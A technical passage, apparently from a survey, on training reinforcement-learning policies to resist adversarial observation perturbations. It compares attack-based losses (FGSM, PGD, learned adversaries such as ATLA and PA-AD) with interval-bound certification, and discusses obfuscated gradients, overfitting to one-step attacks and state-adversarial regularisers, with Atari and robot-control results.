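An attack-based loss needs only a harmful perturbation, not provable bounds on the network's outputs. Training can apply this perturbation when computing the loss or during play. In the first case, the policy acts on clean observations, and the training procedure perturbs the stored observations later. In the second, the policy acts on perturbed observations, so the attack changes the course of the episode.

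When the attack is inside the loss, the policy visits the same states as in clean play and learns how to respond to false observations there. Attacks during play push it into states it would otherwise rarely reach, and its return then includes the later effects of each mistake. It can therefore learn to recover from bad positions and to avoid places where one mistake is fatal, like the route past the bomb in WocaR-RL's example. But a strong attacker can keep the policy from getting the rewards it needs to learn from.

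### Choosing the attack's objective

The usual attack, borrowed from image classification, is designed only to change the policy's action, and the new action may be nearly as good. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues, 2017) therefore defines an attack as a perturbation that makes the worst action, the one with the lowest Q-value in the true state, more likely.

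The simpler of Pattanaik and colleagues' two attacks needs no gradient. It adds random noise to the observation several times, looks up the true-state value of the action the network would choose each time, and keeps the noise that led to the lowest value. The gradient version converts the Q-values into probabilities and minimises $-\log\pi(a_w|s+\delta)$, where $a_w$ is the worst action. Both attacks rely on the Q-values being roughly right. Pattanaik and colleagues used them in training mainly to prepare policies for changes in mass or friction, not for an attacker.

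An attack that aims for the policy's worst action is often no stronger than one that only steers it away from its best action. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, ran both attacks on undefended DQNs in seven Atari games, with budgets of 0.001 or less. The worst-action attack did less damage in six of them. In Pong, with a budget of 0.0002, the policy averaged 14 under the worst-action attack and −10 under the other. A likely reason is that such small perturbations often cannot make the policy choose the worst action, and an attack aimed only at that action does not search for other bad ones.

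A third objective is to minimise the expected value of the action the policy will take:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \sum_a\pi(a|s+\delta)\,Q(s,a).$$

If $\pi$ is a softmax, which turns a score for each action into a probability, the slope of this sum with respect to the score of action $b$ is $\pi(b|s+\delta)\,[Q(s,b)-\bar Q]$, where $\bar Q$ is the current value of the sum. The attack therefore raises the score of every action worth less than the average, most strongly those that are both bad and already fairly likely. It works without a target action chosen in advance.

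An attacker may know the policy but not the Q-values. *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Wang, 2022) shows that the policy's probabilities can replace them if the policy is optimal and its probabilities are a softmax of the Q-values. In that case $\log\pi(a|s)$ ranks the actions in the same order as $Q(s,a)$, and the attacker can maximise $-\sum_a\pi(a|s+\delta)\log\pi(a|s)$. Early in training the policy is far from optimal, so an action with low probability may be good, and the attack may help the policy.

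### The attack-based DQN loss

Wu and Vorobeychik use the expected-value objective and take its two parts from two networks that a DQN already has. The acting network, which training updates at every step, receives the perturbed observation and determines which action the policy would choose. The target network receives the true observation and determines what that action is worth:

$$\delta^*\approx\arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \text{softmax}\big(Q(s+\delta)\big)\cdot Q_{\text{target}}(s).$$

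Here $Q(s)$ is the list of estimates for all actions, and the dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The estimates must come from the true observation. If they came from the perturbed one, the attack could succeed by lowering every estimate without changing the action.

Suppose both networks value three actions at 2.0, 1.9 and 0.5 on the true observation. The softmax gives them probabilities of 0.47, 0.43 and 0.10, and the objective is 1.800. One perturbation swaps the acting network's first two estimates. The policy changes its action, but the objective only falls to 1.796 because the new action is almost as good. Another perturbation shifts the acting network's estimates to 1.6, 1.5 and 1.8, so the policy takes the worst action and the objective falls to 1.39.

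Training then has to make the network resist the perturbation. Wu and Vorobeychik take the squared-error loss that RADIAL uses as an upper bound, and put the estimate on the perturbed observation where RADIAL has the limit of an interval. With $B$ again standing for the training target, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(B-Q(s+\delta^*,a)\big)^2+\sum_{y\ne a}\big(Q(s,y)-Q(s+\delta^*,y)\big)^2\Big].$$

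If the policy took the first action in the example and the target is 2.0, the loss is 0.02 for the harmless swap and $0.16+0.16+1.69=2.01$ for the harmful perturbation. The 1.69 comes from the third action, whose estimate rose from 0.5 to 1.8. An ordinary DQN loss on the perturbed observation would have included only the 0.16 for the action taken, not the error that made the policy fail.

RADIAL's version takes the least favourable end of each action's interval separately, even though there may be no single perturbation that produces all those values. In the attack-based version, all the estimates come from one real perturbation. The attack also minimises the value of the chosen action instead of maximising the squared error, so even a perfect attack may not find the perturbation with the highest training loss.

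Wu and Vorobeychik's bound-based runs use RADIAL's overlap penalty instead of this squared-error form, so a difference in results could come from the form of the loss as well as from the choice between bounds and attacks.

Wu and Vorobeychik search for $\delta^*$ using FGSM from a random starting point within the budget, a method that had worked well for image classifiers. They found PGD, the obvious choice, too slow because it requires a gradient for every step. Their FGSM step size is 0.375. If this is on the same scale as the budget, which never exceeds about 0.1 in their runs, one step moves a pixel past the end of its permitted range wherever it started, and clipping returns it to that end. The random start would then affect the result only by changing the point where the gradient is computed.

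Wu and Vorobeychik save more time by storing the perturbation. A DQN trains on random samples from a replay buffer of recent transitions, so it uses the same transition repeatedly. They compute $\delta$ once and store it with the transition, as $(s,a,s',r,\delta)$. The stored $\delta$ becomes outdated as the network changes. It is still within its budget, so the loss remains a valid lower bound on the worst case, but the network may already have learned to resist that perturbation. To limit this, they keep 50,000 transitions in the buffer, compared with RADIAL's 200,000. The method needs no extra interaction with the environment and no extra network.

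### Attacking the policy while it plays

Wang's defence is a simple example of an attack during play. At every time step, a seven-step PGD attack perturbs the observation, the policy acts on the perturbed observation, and PPO learns from the resulting episodes. The attack uses the policy's probabilities instead of Q-values, because data from perturbed play would give poor estimates of action values in clean play. In the Atari game Boxing, the trained policies were about equally robust to three attack objectives. In SpaceInvaders, the attack based on the policy's probabilities still lowered the return significantly more than the other two.

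A gradient attack like this considers one observation at a time. A stronger attacker would accept a small loss now to reduce the policy's return by more later, and finding such an attack is itself a reinforcement learning problem. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) holds the policy fixed and treats it as part of the environment. The adversary observes the true state $s$ and outputs a perturbation, which the procedure clips to the budget. The policy acts on the perturbed observation, and the adversary receives $-r$ when the policy receives $r$. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can then train the adversary without access to the policy's gradients.

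Zhang and colleagues use a small grid world to show that sensitive networks are only part of the problem. The policy is a perfect lookup table rather than a network, and it walks to a goal while avoiding traps. An adversary that can shift the observed position by one cell repeatedly makes the policy walk into a trap. Smoothing a network's outputs cannot fix this, because the error is in the observed position and the policy already responds correctly to what it observes.

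Memory can recover much of the reward lost to an attack. Against a fixed adversary, the policy has to infer the true state from unreliable observations, and earlier observations and actions help it do so. In the grid world, an approximate solver found a policy with eight memory states that earned close to the full reward despite the attack. For larger tasks, Zhang and colleagues used an LSTM, a network that carries information from one time step to the next.

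Zhang and colleagues call their training method ATLA, for alternating training with learned adversaries. In each round, the policy first plays a batch of steps against the current adversary, and PPO updates the policy. The policy then stays fixed while it plays another batch, and PPO updates the adversary. The policy must learn from the perturbed observations it received, because in their experiments it did worse when trained on the true ones.

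They tested ATLA on four simulated robots that earn reward mainly by moving forward. The table gives the lowest average return across six types of attack, including newly trained adversaries, for the median of 21 trained policies. The second results column is for policies trained on a gradient attack like that of Pattanaik and colleagues.

| Robot | Ordinary PPO | Gradient attack in training | ATLA | ATLA with LSTM |
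|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 636 | 291 | 976 | 1,224 |
| Walker2d | 1,086 | 733 | 2,213 | 3,219 |
| HalfCheetah | −660 | 447 | 2,170 | 2,485 |
| Ant | −872 | −672 | 33 | 716 |

Training on the weaker attack gave lower scores than ordinary PPO on Hopper and Walker2d, while ATLA gave higher scores on every robot. Adding an LSTM to ATLA raised the score for every robot, but the LSTM helped less without an adversary in training. LSTM policies trained that way scored 784, 1,259, −886 and −513 on the same four robots, somewhat better than ordinary PPO on three and worse on HalfCheetah. ATLA did worst on Ant, which has 111 sensor readings, against 11 for Hopper and 17 for the other two. The adversary must choose a perturbation for every reading, so its task gets harder as the number of readings grows. Zhang and colleagues got much better results on Ant by adding a state-adversarial regulariser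 to ATLA.

ATLA also takes a lot of computation. Half of the steps played go to training the adversary, which needs its own policy and value networks. Andam and colleagues estimate that the second agent roughly doubles the computation required.

### Letting the adversary pick an action

Learning perturbations directly fails on images. Sun and colleagues trained an adversary this way against ordinary DQNs on Atari, and in Pong the attacked policy still averaged 20 out of 21 points at a perturbation budget of 0.0002. The adversary had to learn from rewards alone how to set thousands of pixels.

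Their alternative, PA-AD, divides the work. A learned "director" decides what the policy should be made to do, and an "actor", which is an ordinary gradient attack with nothing to learn, looks for a perturbation that makes the policy do it. Against a DQN, the director names a target action $\hat a$, and the actor tries to solve

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\Big[\pi(\hat a|s+\delta)-\max_{a\ne\hat a}\pi(a|s+\delta)\Big].$$

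The policy takes the target action when this difference is positive. For a robot, the director outputs a joint movement, and the actor brings the policy's output as close to it as the budget allows. The director's reward is $-r$, so it learns from experience which wrong action does the most damage over the rest of the episode. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, so the director has far fewer options than it would if it chose pixels. Against the same Pong policies, with the same budget and number of training steps, PA-AD lowered the average score to −21.

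Sun and colleagues prove that an optimal director and an actor that always finds the best perturbation for its target together form the strongest possible attacker. In practice the actor uses gradients, so it can fail wherever gradient attacks fail. It also needs access to the policy's weights, which the defender already has during training.

PA-ATLA is ATLA with this adversary. It still needs extra interaction with the environment and a second agent, but Sun and colleagues report that it needs fewer training steps than ATLA. They compared it with ATLA policies that had both an LSTM and the regulariser. Each method did better against the type of attacker it had trained with. Under PA-AD attacks, PA-ATLA scored higher on all four robots, with 2,986 against 220 on Ant and 2,521 against 1,232 on Hopper. Under attackers that learn perturbations directly, as in ATLA's training, ATLA scored higher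 on all four, but by much smaller margins, with 3,765 against 3,694 on Ant and 1,772 against 1,529 on Hopper. PA-ATLA's lowest score across all the attacks was higher than ATLA's on every robot.

### When the attacker is too strong

Training against the strongest available attacker can greatly reduce a policy's clean return, which is the return it earns when not under attack. In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025), policies trained to maximise their return under the strongest adversary had lower clean returns than ordinary PPO, by 32% on Hopper, 56% on Walker2d, 68% on Ant and 72% on HalfCheetah. They were much more robust, but on HalfCheetah, for example, their worst return under attack was 1,079 and their clean return was only 1,412.

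Li and colleagues argue that robustness and good play often do not conflict. When perturbations never change which action is best in the true state, the best policy without attacks is also the best policy under attack. The grid world is different because neighbouring cells can require different moves. On this account, the difficulty is finding that policy. Gradient training improves a policy in small steps and stops when no small step helps. A strong adversary sharply lowers the return of every fragile policy, so a robust but mediocre policy may be surrounded by worse ones, even though a policy that is both robust and good exists further away. In a toy problem with two states and two actions, training got stuck at a poor solution from about a third of the starting policies.

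The drop in clean return depends on how the training is done. In the ATLA experiments without an LSTM or regulariser, clean returns were only 14% to 30% below those of ordinary PPO. ATLA updates its adversary just once for each policy update, so the adversary may lag behind and never become as strong as the budget permits. This unintended weakness could explain the smaller drop, though the two studies also differ in other details.

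Li and colleagues deliberately weaken the adversary in their method, BARPO. Instead of minimising the return, the adversary selects the perturbation that most changes the policy's action probabilities at the current step, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. A state-adversarial regulariser uses the same kind of perturbation to compute a penalty that it adds to the loss, whereas BARPO has the policy act under the attack during training. Because the adversary doesn't account for whether the new action is any worse, its attacks are weaker and leave the policy more reward to learn from.

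This change alone raised clean returns by 75% to 156% relative to training with the strongest adversary. It also raised the lowest return under attack by 4% on Hopper, 61% on Ant, 173% on Walker2d and 209% on HalfCheetah. The full version, BAR-PPO, adds the ordinary PPO loss on clean observations. The table gives clean returns, followed by the lowest average return under six attacks, including PA-AD.

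| Robot | Ordinary PPO | Strongest adversary | BAR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Approximating the inner maximum more closely therefore does not always improve training. Policies trained against the adversary that comes closer to the true worst case had a lower worst-case return than those trained against the adversary with a cruder objective.

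### Adjusting the strength to the state

Wu and Vorobeychik's curriculum raises the attack budget in phases but applies the same budget in every state. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the right attack strength depends on the state. In their example, a policy on open ground can recover even when an attacker hides nearly everything from it, but the same attack on a narrow bridge makes crossing impossible however long the policy trains. If there is another route, the policy should learn to take it, but if the bridge is the only one, the attack there has to be weak enough that crossing remains possible.

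They therefore allow an attack only if a policy adapted to it could still earn a set share $\beta$ of what is at stake:

$$Q_{\text{attack}}(s,a)\ \ge\ Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)+\beta\,\big(Q_{\text{clean}}(s,a)-Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big).$$

The three values are the best achievable returns under this attack, under the strongest attack and with no attack. If the clean return is 100, the worst is 20 and $\beta$ is 0.6, the best achievable return under this attack must be at least 68. The share $\beta$ also determines how cautious the policy becomes. Roughly, the policy prefers a safer action when the gain in worst-case return is more than $\beta/(1-\beta)$ times the loss in clean return. This ratio is 1.5 at $\beta=0.6$ and about 0.43 at $\beta=0.3$.

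These best achievable returns are unknown in a large task, so Schott and colleagues estimate them for a slightly outdated copy of the policy. A gradient attack sets the perturbation's direction, and two extra networks estimate the return for different perturbation sizes. The method searches 40 candidate sizes for the largest that still meets the condition. It then draws the actual size at random, usually below that limit, so that the networks train on enough variety to keep their estimates accurate.

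In tests on HalfCheetah, policies trained with a share $\beta$ between 0.3 and 0.7 performed well across the whole range of attack sizes, and $\beta=0.6$ was best. Policies trained with one fixed attack size were robust at that size but not at much smaller or larger ones. Drawing the size at random in every state gave broader robustness, but at every attack size and on clean observations, those policies scored lower than the one trained with $\beta=0.6$. The evidence is thin because the tests covered only one robot, with three training runs per setting, and used gradient attacks instead of the learned adversaries that did the most damage to earlier defences.

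## How each loss goes wrong

Two very small networks show how bound-based and attack-based losses fail. Each network takes one number $x$ as its observation. Its output $g$ is the estimated value of the right action minus that of the best wrong action, so the policy acts correctly wherever $g$ is above zero. The true observation is $x=0$ and the perturbation budget is 1, so an attacker can move $x$ anywhere between −1 and 1.

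### A safe policy with a bad bound

One network has two ReLUs:

$$g(x)=\text{ReLU}(x+0.5)+\text{ReLU}(0.5-x)-0.5.$$

When $x$ is between −0.5 and 0.5, both ReLUs are active, $x$ cancels out and $g$ is 0.5. Outside that range, only one ReLU is active and $g$ equals $|x|$, which is larger than 0.5. The lowest gap is therefore 0.5, so no perturbation within the budget can change the action.

IBP bounds each ReLU's input between −0.5 and 1.5, so each ReLU's output lies between 0 and 1.5. The lower bound for $g$ is then $0+0-0.5=-0.5$. Both ReLUs can be zero only if $x$ is at most −0.5 and at least 0.5, which is impossible, but IBP bounds the two ReLUs separately and ignores their shared input. A bound-based loss would therefore penalise this policy for a mistake that no attacker can cause.

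Training can remove the penalty by making the network less accurate. Suppose the network multiplies $x$ by a weight $w$ in both ReLUs. The lower limit reaches zero only when $w$ has fallen to 0.25, and by then $g$ is 0.5 for every $x$ in the budget. The new network has lost the larger lead that the original correctly gave the right action near the ends of the range. Training could instead add 0.5 to the output, but then every estimated gap would be too large by 0.5.

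A gradient attack gives the correct result for this network, though partly by luck. It starts at $x=0$, where the slope is zero, so it stays there, and that point happens to be a minimum.

### A fragile policy that passes the attack

The other network has one ReLU:

$$g(x)=1-4\,\text{ReLU}(x-0.5).$$

The gap $g$ is 1 until $x$ passes 0.5 and then falls steeply, reaching −1 at $x=1$. An attacker can therefore make the policy choose the wrong action. IBP finds the exact range of the gap. It bounds the ReLU's input between −1.5 and 0.5, its output between 0 and 0.5, and $g$ between −1 and 1.

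At $x=0$, however, the ReLU is inactive and the gradient is zero, so plain FGSM finds no perturbation and returns a gap of 1. PGD started from the same point does no better, however many steps it takes. The attack-based loss then equals the clean loss, so the attack adds no training signal for changing the weights.

A random start drawn uniformly from −1 to 1 helps only when it lands above 0.5, where the gradient is usable. This happens one time in four, and a single full step then reaches $x=1$. With ten random starts, the attack would find the flaw about 94% of the time. The odds can be far worse in an image. If the slope appeared only when five separate pixels were each in the top quarter of their range, one start in 1,024 would find it.

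### Why interval bounds loosen

In the two-ReLU network, the error grows with the budget. For a budget $\epsilon$ up to 0.5, both ReLUs stay active and the true minimum stays at 0.5, but IBP gives a lower limit of $0.5-2\epsilon$. IBP can therefore prove the policy safe for budgets below 0.25 but not for larger ones. In a bigger network, a larger budget also leaves more ReLUs whose input could have either sign, and each of these can add to the error.

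Depth adds to the error even without ReLUs. Two affine layers with weights $W_1$ and $W_2$ act like one layer with weights $W_2W_1$, so a perturbation can move the outputs by at most $|W_2W_1|\,r$, where $r$ is the vector of input radii. IBP takes absolute values at each layer and gets $|W_2|\,|W_1|\,r$, which is never smaller because it adds up contributions that would partly cancel in the real network.

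The difference can be large. Suppose every layer has 100 units, and all weights have the same size but random signs. Each entry of $W_2W_1$ is then a sum of 100 terms that mostly cancel, so it is typically only about as large as 8 terms, while IBP counts all 100. The interval is about 12 times too wide after two layers and about 125 times too wide after three. These figures are for random weights, and training on the bound narrows the intervals by changing the weights so that the terms cancel less.

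Wu and Vorobeychik argue that because IBP is loose, its bounds are meaningful only for small budgets, which limits how much robustness it can produce. But their own results suggest the limit is less strict. Their bound-trained policies for BankHeist and RoadRunner kept most of their score under attacks of 10/255, ten times the budget RADIAL was trained with.

Bound-based losses usually go wrong by over-regularising, or restricting the network more than robustness requires. IBP's radius depends on the absolute size of the weights, so the penalty discourages large weights even where their effects cancel. In the extreme case, the network's output is constant, so its intervals have zero width but it is useless for playing a game. RADIAL's upper-bound loss came close to this in Freeway, where the policy hardly reacted to the screen.

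Wu and Vorobeychik saw a similar collapse when they kept raising the budget in bound-based training. The clean score did not tend to rise as the budget grew, and when it dropped sharply, robustness often dropped too, so over-regularising a policy can reduce both. They therefore repeated a phase up to three times if the clean score was too low, and stopped after two consecutive phases below a set threshold.

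### Tighter bounds, worse training

A natural remedy is a tighter bound. CROWN, for example, finds the exact lower bound for the two-ReLU network. It replaces each ReLU with a straight line that bounds it from below, which gives $(x+0.5)+(0.5-x)-0.5=0.5$. But training with tighter bounds has often produced worse image classifiers. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović et al., 2021) investigates why.

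They trained the same network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, with five bounding methods and a budget of 0.3. They measured each method's tightness by applying it to an ordinary network and recording how many images it could certify as the budget grew. A higher score means a tighter bound.

| Bounding method | Tightness score | Images certified after training |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
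| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

IBP gave the best result even though it has the loosest bounds. Jovanović and colleagues prove that if one method is strictly tighter than another, its best weights certify at least as many images, because the tighter method can use the looser method's best weights and certify every image that the looser one does. hBox is strictly tighter than IBP, so weights at least as good as IBP's must exist for it, and it did worse because gradient descent did not find them.

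One reason is that some tighter bounds jump when the weights change slightly. For a ReLU whose input lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$, CROWN uses zero as the lower line if $u\le-l$, and the input itself if $u$ is larger. If $l=-1$, raising $u$ from 0.99 to 1.01 drops the ReLU's lower limit from 0 to −1. The gradient on either side does not reflect this jump, so a training step can suddenly increase the loss. hBox and CROWN-IBP also have such jumps, but IBP does not.

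The other reason is sensitivity, or how sharply the loss bends as the weights change. Jovanović and colleagues do not list DeepZ as discontinuous, so its problem is probably sensitivity. Its lines have slope $u/(u-l)$, and substituting one layer's lines into the next multiplies many such ratios. The researchers also tried to repair the tighter methods, but improving one property often made another worse.

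The evidence from policies is mixed. IBP worked well with RADIAL's overlap penalty but ruined SA-DQN's performance in BankHeist. A loose bound may be easy to optimise, but the policy can still collapse if the penalty is very sensitive to the bound's errors.

### Obfuscated gradients

The one-ReLU network is a simple case of obfuscated gradients, where the gradient gives an attack no useful direction even though a harmful perturbation exists. FGSM and PGD use only the gradient's sign, so a small gradient does not in itself stop them. They fail when the gradient is exactly zero, is so small that it rounds to zero, or points away from the harmful region.

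Bound-based training can also produce such a network, even though it does not depend on finding an attack. With a budget of 0.5 instead of 1, IBP correctly proves that the one-ReLU network has a gap of 1 throughout the budget, so a bound-based loss would not penalize the network. The network is flat over the range that training covered and fragile just beyond it, so an attack with a larger budget starts in the flat region.

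Something like this seems to have happened in Pong. Wu and Vorobeychik found that the gradients of their bound-trained Pong model were nearly zero almost everywhere. The median of three training runs still had a perfect score of 21 under a 30-step PGD attack at 25/255. FGSM reduced the score to −20.7 with a single random start and to −21 with 1,000 random starts per observation. At 20/255, the policy still averaged 12.3 against FGSM with one random start, but 1,000 starts reduced the score to about −21.

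The same failure is even clearer in RoadRunner. One bound-trained policy had exactly the same average score and standard error under PGD at 5/255, 10/255 and 15/255 as with no attack, so PGD apparently never changed an action. At 15/255, FGSM with 1,000 random starts cut the score from 41,045 to 6,350.

Testing only with PGD would have made both policies look almost invulnerable, so Wu and Vorobeychik ran four attacks and kept the lowest score. They found that an attack with many random starts often did the most damage to policies with obfuscated gradients, while PGD was usually stronger against other policies.

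Obfuscated gradients can also hinder attack-based training, which needs harmful perturbations to learn from. Attacks find few of these when the network has no useful gradients. Wu and Vorobeychik could not continue training their bound-trained Pong policy on attacks, and they think obfuscated gradients were the cause. A policy that scores well on a bound-based loss can therefore be a poor starting point for training with an attack-based loss.

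### Overfitting to one-step attacks

A one-step attack can also overshoot the minimum even when the gradient points in the right direction. Suppose the gap falls steadily from 1 at $x=0$ to −1 at $x=0.5$, then rises back to 1 at $x=1$. FGSM follows the downward slope at $x=0$ and jumps the full distance to $x=1$, where the gap is 1 again. PGD with steps of 0.25 reaches the minimum on its second step.

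Training on FGSM can create networks like this. FGSM moves every pixel to the edge of its range, so the network can lower its training loss by becoming robust at those extreme points while staying vulnerable between them. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand et al., 2024) describes the result in image classifiers, called catastrophic overfitting. The network stays robust to the one-step attack, but its accuracy under PGD quickly falls to about 0%. The training loss doesn't show this failure because it is computed only on the one-step attack, which the network still resists.

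A common remedy for moderate budgets is to start FGSM from a random point and use a step of 1.25 times the budget. About 37% of pixels then end up inside their range instead of at its edge, so the network trains on more varied perturbations. A later version, N-FGSM, draws the starting point from a range twice as wide and does not clip the result back to the budget. For stronger attacks, N-FGSM may also need a penalty that keeps the network close to linear around each input.

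Wu and Vorobeychik use a step of 0.375. This is 1.25 times 0.3, the budget often used for MNIST, but more than three times 30/255, the largest budget they set for training with this attack. If the step and budget are on the same scale, the step pushes nearly every pixel to the edge of its allowed range wherever it starts, so the random start adds less variety than intended. This may make the method more prone to overfitting.

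Some of their policies show signs of it. One Pong policy, trained on attacks at a fixed budget of 25/255, scored 19.6 under the one-step attack at that budget and −21 under PGD. This gap alone is weak evidence, since PGD is the stronger attack against many policies. A BankHeist policy trained at 15/255 gives clearer evidence. Its score under the one-step attack rose from 228.5 at 5/255 to 422.5 at 15/255, although a larger budget should make the attacker stronger, and it scored zero under PGD at 15/255. It seems to have learned to resist the one-step attack at the budget used in training, without becoming robust to other perturbations.

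In FruitBot, Wu and Vorobeychik added a rule to stop PPO training when the policy kept a nearly perfect score under the one-step attack at the target budget but was not robust to PGD. By then the one-step attack no longer produced useful examples, and they report that further training would have made the policy less robust. In Jumper, one-step attacks were ineffective, so they trained with 10-step PGD instead.

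More attack steps reduce the risk but do not guarantee that the attack finds the worst case. PGD started from $x=0$ still fails on the one-ReLU network. Some losses for image classifiers add a bound to a one-step attack to prevent the overfitting. De Palma, Durand and colleagues argue that this should work because networks trained on multi-step attacks are more nearly linear around each input and have lower IBP losses.

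### What a low loss proves

If the bound on the gap stays above zero, no perturbation within the budget can change the action, and if an attack changes the action, the policy is vulnerable. A bound below zero is inconclusive, as with the two-ReLU network, and so is a failed attack, as with the one-ReLU network.

Branch and bound can sometimes settle the open cases with more computation, by dividing the problem into parts and bounding each one separately. Splitting the two-ReLU network's input range into eight equal pieces lets IBP prove that the gap is at least 0.25 everywhere. An image has too many pixels to split this way, so the methods that De Palma and colleagues describe in their earlier work on mixed losses split each undecided ReLU into its two linear parts instead. Even these methods take too long on most networks trained with attacks, so the lack of a certificate for such a network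 is weak evidence that it is fragile.

A low bound-based loss certifies only the states that someone has checked using the final weights. A low average loss during training isn't enough, because the average can include states with bad bounds and the policy will meet new states later. A certificate for one action also doesn't cover what happens after another action changes.

For a deterministic policy, however, certificates can cover a whole recorded episode. If the first action cannot change, the attacked game reaches the same next state as the clean one, provided that any randomness in the game is the same. The same reasoning applies to each later step, as long as every action so far is certified. After an uncertified action, the game may enter states that nobody has checked. Even a policy with 99.4% of its actions certified, like RADIAL's in RoadRunner, would have about six uncertified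 actions in 1,000 steps.

A certified action can also be wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position* that a certificate guarantees only that the output stays the same near a given input, not that the output is correct or that nobody has already tampered with the input. A classifier that always gives the same answer is certified everywhere, however inaccurate it is. Cullen and colleagues also point out that a guarantee against small changes to pixel values is unlikely to cover other attacks, such as rotating the image.

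The point about tampering is less serious if the attacker stays within the budget. Suppose an attacker has changed the policy's observation by at most $\epsilon$. The true observation is then within $\epsilon$ of the received one. If a certificate shows that the action is constant over that whole range, the policy would have taken the same action on the true observation, though that action may still be a bad one.

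Other certificates bound the total reward directly. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) reviews several methods that do this by adding random noise to each observation before the policy acts. The guarantee then applies to the noisy policy, not the original one. The paper's own method also limits the total perturbation over an episode instead of setting a separate limit for each step.

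This difference matters for games. If the total is measured by Euclidean length, changing every pixel of an 84-by-84 screen by one brightness level counts as a change of about 0.33. The squares of these changes add up across frames, so a total budget of 1 would cover only about nine such frames. Li, Panda and Xiang also found that training a policy to be more risk-averse raised its guaranteed return up to a point, then lowered it.

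An attack-based loss offers no certificate, even for the states used in training. A low value means only that one attack, with particular settings, did little damage. Testing with stronger and more varied attacks gives better evidence of robustness but cannot prove it. Still, attack-trained networks often do well under strong attacks, while certified results are much weaker. In the earlier ImageNet results that De Palma and colleagues cite, the best accuracy under attack was 57.7% at a budget of 4/255. The best provable accuracy was 9.54%, on smaller versions of the images and at a budget of only 1/255.

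### Cost per update

IBP needs about the same amount of computation at every update, while tighter bounds can need too much time and memory for large networks. Attacks with more steps need more computation, so 10-step PGD needs about ten times as much as FGSM.

The extra attack steps can take up most of the training time. One of Wu and Vorobeychik's training runs took 10 hours in FruitBot with one-step attacks, and another took 34 hours in Jumper with 10-step PGD. Both runs used the same type of graphics card and the same number of game steps. The games differ, so the number of attack steps may not explain all of the extra time.

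## One regulariser solved by bounds and by attacks

Most comparisons of bound-based and attack-based training change more than one thing. In Wu and Vorobeychik's experiments, for example, the two losses also have different forms. The state-adversarial regulariser allows a more controlled test. It penalises the largest change in the policy's output that a perturbation within the budget can cause, and training can either bound that maximum from above or use an attack to estimate it from below. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the regulariser in the paper that formalised observation attacks, tried both methods on Atari games and simulated robots.

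### From the theorem to a penalty

The regulariser comes from a theorem that bounds the return lost under attack in terms of the largest change in the policy's action probabilities. The proof treats the attacked policy as a separate policy that acts in each state as the original would on the perturbed observation. It then applies an older result that limits how far two policies can differ in value when their action probabilities are similar.

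A small example from the same paper has three states and two actions. In state 1 only the second action earns a reward of 1, and in states 2 and 3 only the first action does. The attacker can make any state look like any other. With $\gamma=0.99$, the policy that is best without an attack has a value of 100, but the attacker can make it choose the wrong action every time, which reduces its value to 0. A policy that picks actions at random has a value of 50 with or without the attacker, because it ignores what it observes.

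A penalty on output changes would favour such a policy if used alone, so training multiplies the penalty by a coefficient $\kappa_{\text{reg}}$ and adds it to the ordinary loss.

The theorem refers to the largest change over all states, which nobody can compute for a large task, so Zhang and colleagues sum over the states visited in training instead. They also replace the theorem's measure of change, the total variation distance, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is easier to compute and limits it:

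$$D_{\text{TV}}\le\sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}}.$$

For a PPO policy with Gaussian actions, whose variances $\sigma_i^2$ do not depend on the observation, the divergence is just a scaled squared distance between means. The regulariser becomes

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{PPO}}=\frac12\sum_s\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\sum_i\frac{\big(\mu_i(s+\delta)-\mu_i(s)\big)^2}{\sigma_i^2}.$$

Suppose one joint has a standard deviation of 0.5, and perturbations can move its mean from 0.2 to anywhere between 0 and 0.4. The penalty is $\frac12\times0.2^2/0.5^2=0.08$, so the total variation distance is at most 0.2. The exact distance is about 0.16.

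Zhang and colleagues also used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm whose policy outputs a single exact action instead of a distribution. Two different exact actions have no overlap, however close they are. In the derivation, they therefore added Gaussian noise to both, which makes the total variation distance roughly proportional to the distance between the actions. Training penalises the distance between the actions.

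With a DQN, the total variation distance can only be 0 or 1, which gives training no useful gradient, so the penalty uses the Q-values instead. If $a^*$ is the action with the highest estimate on the clean observation,

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{DQN}}=\sum_s\max\Big\{\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \max_{a\ne a^*}\big[Q(s+\delta,a)-Q(s+\delta,a^*)\big],\ -c\Big\}.$$

If the worst perturbation in the budget brings another action's Q-value to 0.3 below that of $a^*$, the inner maximum is −0.3. Training lowers this term until $a^*$ leads by $c$ throughout the budget, and after that the penalty has no further effect. The margin $c$, set to 1, is the fixed gap that Oikarinen and colleagues blamed for SA-DQN's inaccurate estimates. Both Q-values in the formula come from the same perturbed observation, whereas RADIAL compares the ends of separately computed intervals.

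### Two solvers for the same maximum

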